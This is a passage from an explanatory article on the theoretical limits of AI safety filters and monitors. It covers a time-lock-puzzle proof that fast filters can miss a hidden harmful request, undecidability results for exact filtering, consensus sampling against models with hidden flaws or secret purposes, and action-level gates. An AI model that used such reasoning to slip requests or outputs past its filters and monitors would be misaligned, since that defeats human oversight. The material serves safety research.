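- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers working at once.

The proof uses a harmful request locked in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that otherwise resembles a harmless one. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to open it. If the filter could still distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, it would have extracted information about the locked request too quickly, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure. A filter that lets the harmless prompt through must therefore let this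 one through too.

Stacking more fast filters doesn't avoid the result, because a combination that still runs much faster than the model counts as a single filter, which the theorem already covers. Ball and colleagues also prove a version for filters that rewrite prompts, which applies when the filter can make only certain edits and a hidden signal in the text can survive them.

The theorem shows only that a model with this weakness can exist. The model in the proof is built to open the puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in which thieves took more than $60 million. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal numbers as it works, such as the probe in Anthropic's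 newer classifiers.

An output filter may also stop the answer if the text alone shows that it is harmful. Ball and colleagues therefore ask when output filtering would fail too. They describe a setting where harm depends on consequences that neither the model nor the filter can check at the time. One of their examples is a long business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customers.

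For this setting, they prove that for any model there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof again uses a time-lock puzzle, but this one would take any practical filter far too long to open. The measure of harm can depend on the puzzle's contents because it represents what happens in the world and does not have to be a program that anyone can run.

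This result is harder to apply to real products. The proof uses a measure of harm chosen to suit the argument, and many harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, are recognizable from their text. The result is most relevant to outputs whose effects even experts can't predict from the text.

### Policies that no program can decide

Ball and colleagues show that a filter may need too much computation. Amer and colleagues ask whether, with unlimited computation, a filter can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the upstream model can produce any finite string of text, an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can determine in finite time whether any given text is forbidden.

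One half of the proof is immediate, since a program that decides whether a text is forbidden can serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. They can search through prompts and random choices until they find a combination for which the model produces that text. The search must end because the model can produce every text. They then give the prompt and the text to the filter, and its verdict is the answer. The search and the filter together form a program that decides whether any given text is forbidden, so an exact filter cannot exist if no such program can.

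A filter for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only a finite number, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact. For the same reason, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Whether a policy is decidable depends on what it forbids:

| Policy | Can an exact filter exist? |
|---|---|
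| Block any text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Block false statements of arithmetic and no true ones | No |
| Block programs that would ever take a harmful action | No |
| The same, for programs certain to finish within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance | Yes, by running them |

The result for programs follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. A program could run a calculation and take a harmful action only if the calculation ends. A filter that could always determine whether such a program is harmful could also determine whether any calculation ends, so no such filter can exist.

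Real models have a maximum output length, so they don't strictly meet the theorem's main assumption. The limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so an exact filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous table of verdicts. But for an undecidable policy, no single procedure can produce the correct table for every possible maximum length, and Amer and colleagues do not claim that anyone could build a particular table. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a promise of perfect filtering based on meaning or effects, but it provides no estimate of how often a filter in use will fail.

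### Low error rates despite the limits

Neither impossibility result rules out a filter that is almost always right in ordinary use, as Amer and colleagues show. For any pattern of traffic, a finite set of texts makes up nearly all of it, say 99.9%. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the traffic. Such a filter exists for every policy, but there is no general method of building it when the policy is undecidable.

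A filter with a low average error rate can still fail often against someone who looks for its errors. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output half of the time, then one use in 20,000 produces a forbidden output, even if the filter makes almost no errors on everyone else's requests. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that harmful outputs became less common as filters used more computation, but the rate levelled off above zero. This is evidence about the filters tested, and better ones might level off at a lower rate.

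Another approach avoids judging the output's content at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare how likely several models are to produce the same output. If one model has a hidden flaw or a secret purpose, its harmful outputs will usually be ones that the other models would almost never write. The procedure works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
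2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would produce that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is not accepted, try again, up to R times, and then give no answer.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. Suppose three of five models each produce an unsafe output once in a million answers. With s = 3 and R = 20, the combined system produces one at most once in 50,000 answers, whatever the other two models do. This holds even if nobody knows which three are safe or can recognize an unsafe output.

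The guarantee is weak if the models share a flaw, and Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models. Even safe models word long answers so differently that the procedure would often give no answer. It may therefore suit short or standardized outputs better than open conversation.

### Rules that software can enforce exactly

A monitor can enforce a rule about a specific action without judging meaning. No filter can always determine from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a file. But Amer and colleagues show that a monitor watching the program run can enforce a ban on deletion exactly, because it only has to check whether the next action is a deletion and, if so, stop it. The monitor must see every action and be able to stop each one in time. The rule must also concern the action itself, since a monitor that has to decide whether an email is misleading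 must again judge meaning.

Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments to describe which rules of this kind a gate can enforce. The gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can also stop all messages after the user withdraws permission. In both cases, the assistant would break the rule at an identifiable step, which the gate can block.

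A gate that checks each action before it runs cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the assistant makes the payment, the gate cannot determine whether the confirmation will come, and it cannot reverse the payment later. A ban on sending private information to unapproved addresses is difficult to enforce because a fallible model has to decide what counts as private. A developer could instead forbid all emails to unapproved addresses. Software can enforce that rule exactly, but it will also block harmless messages to those addresses.
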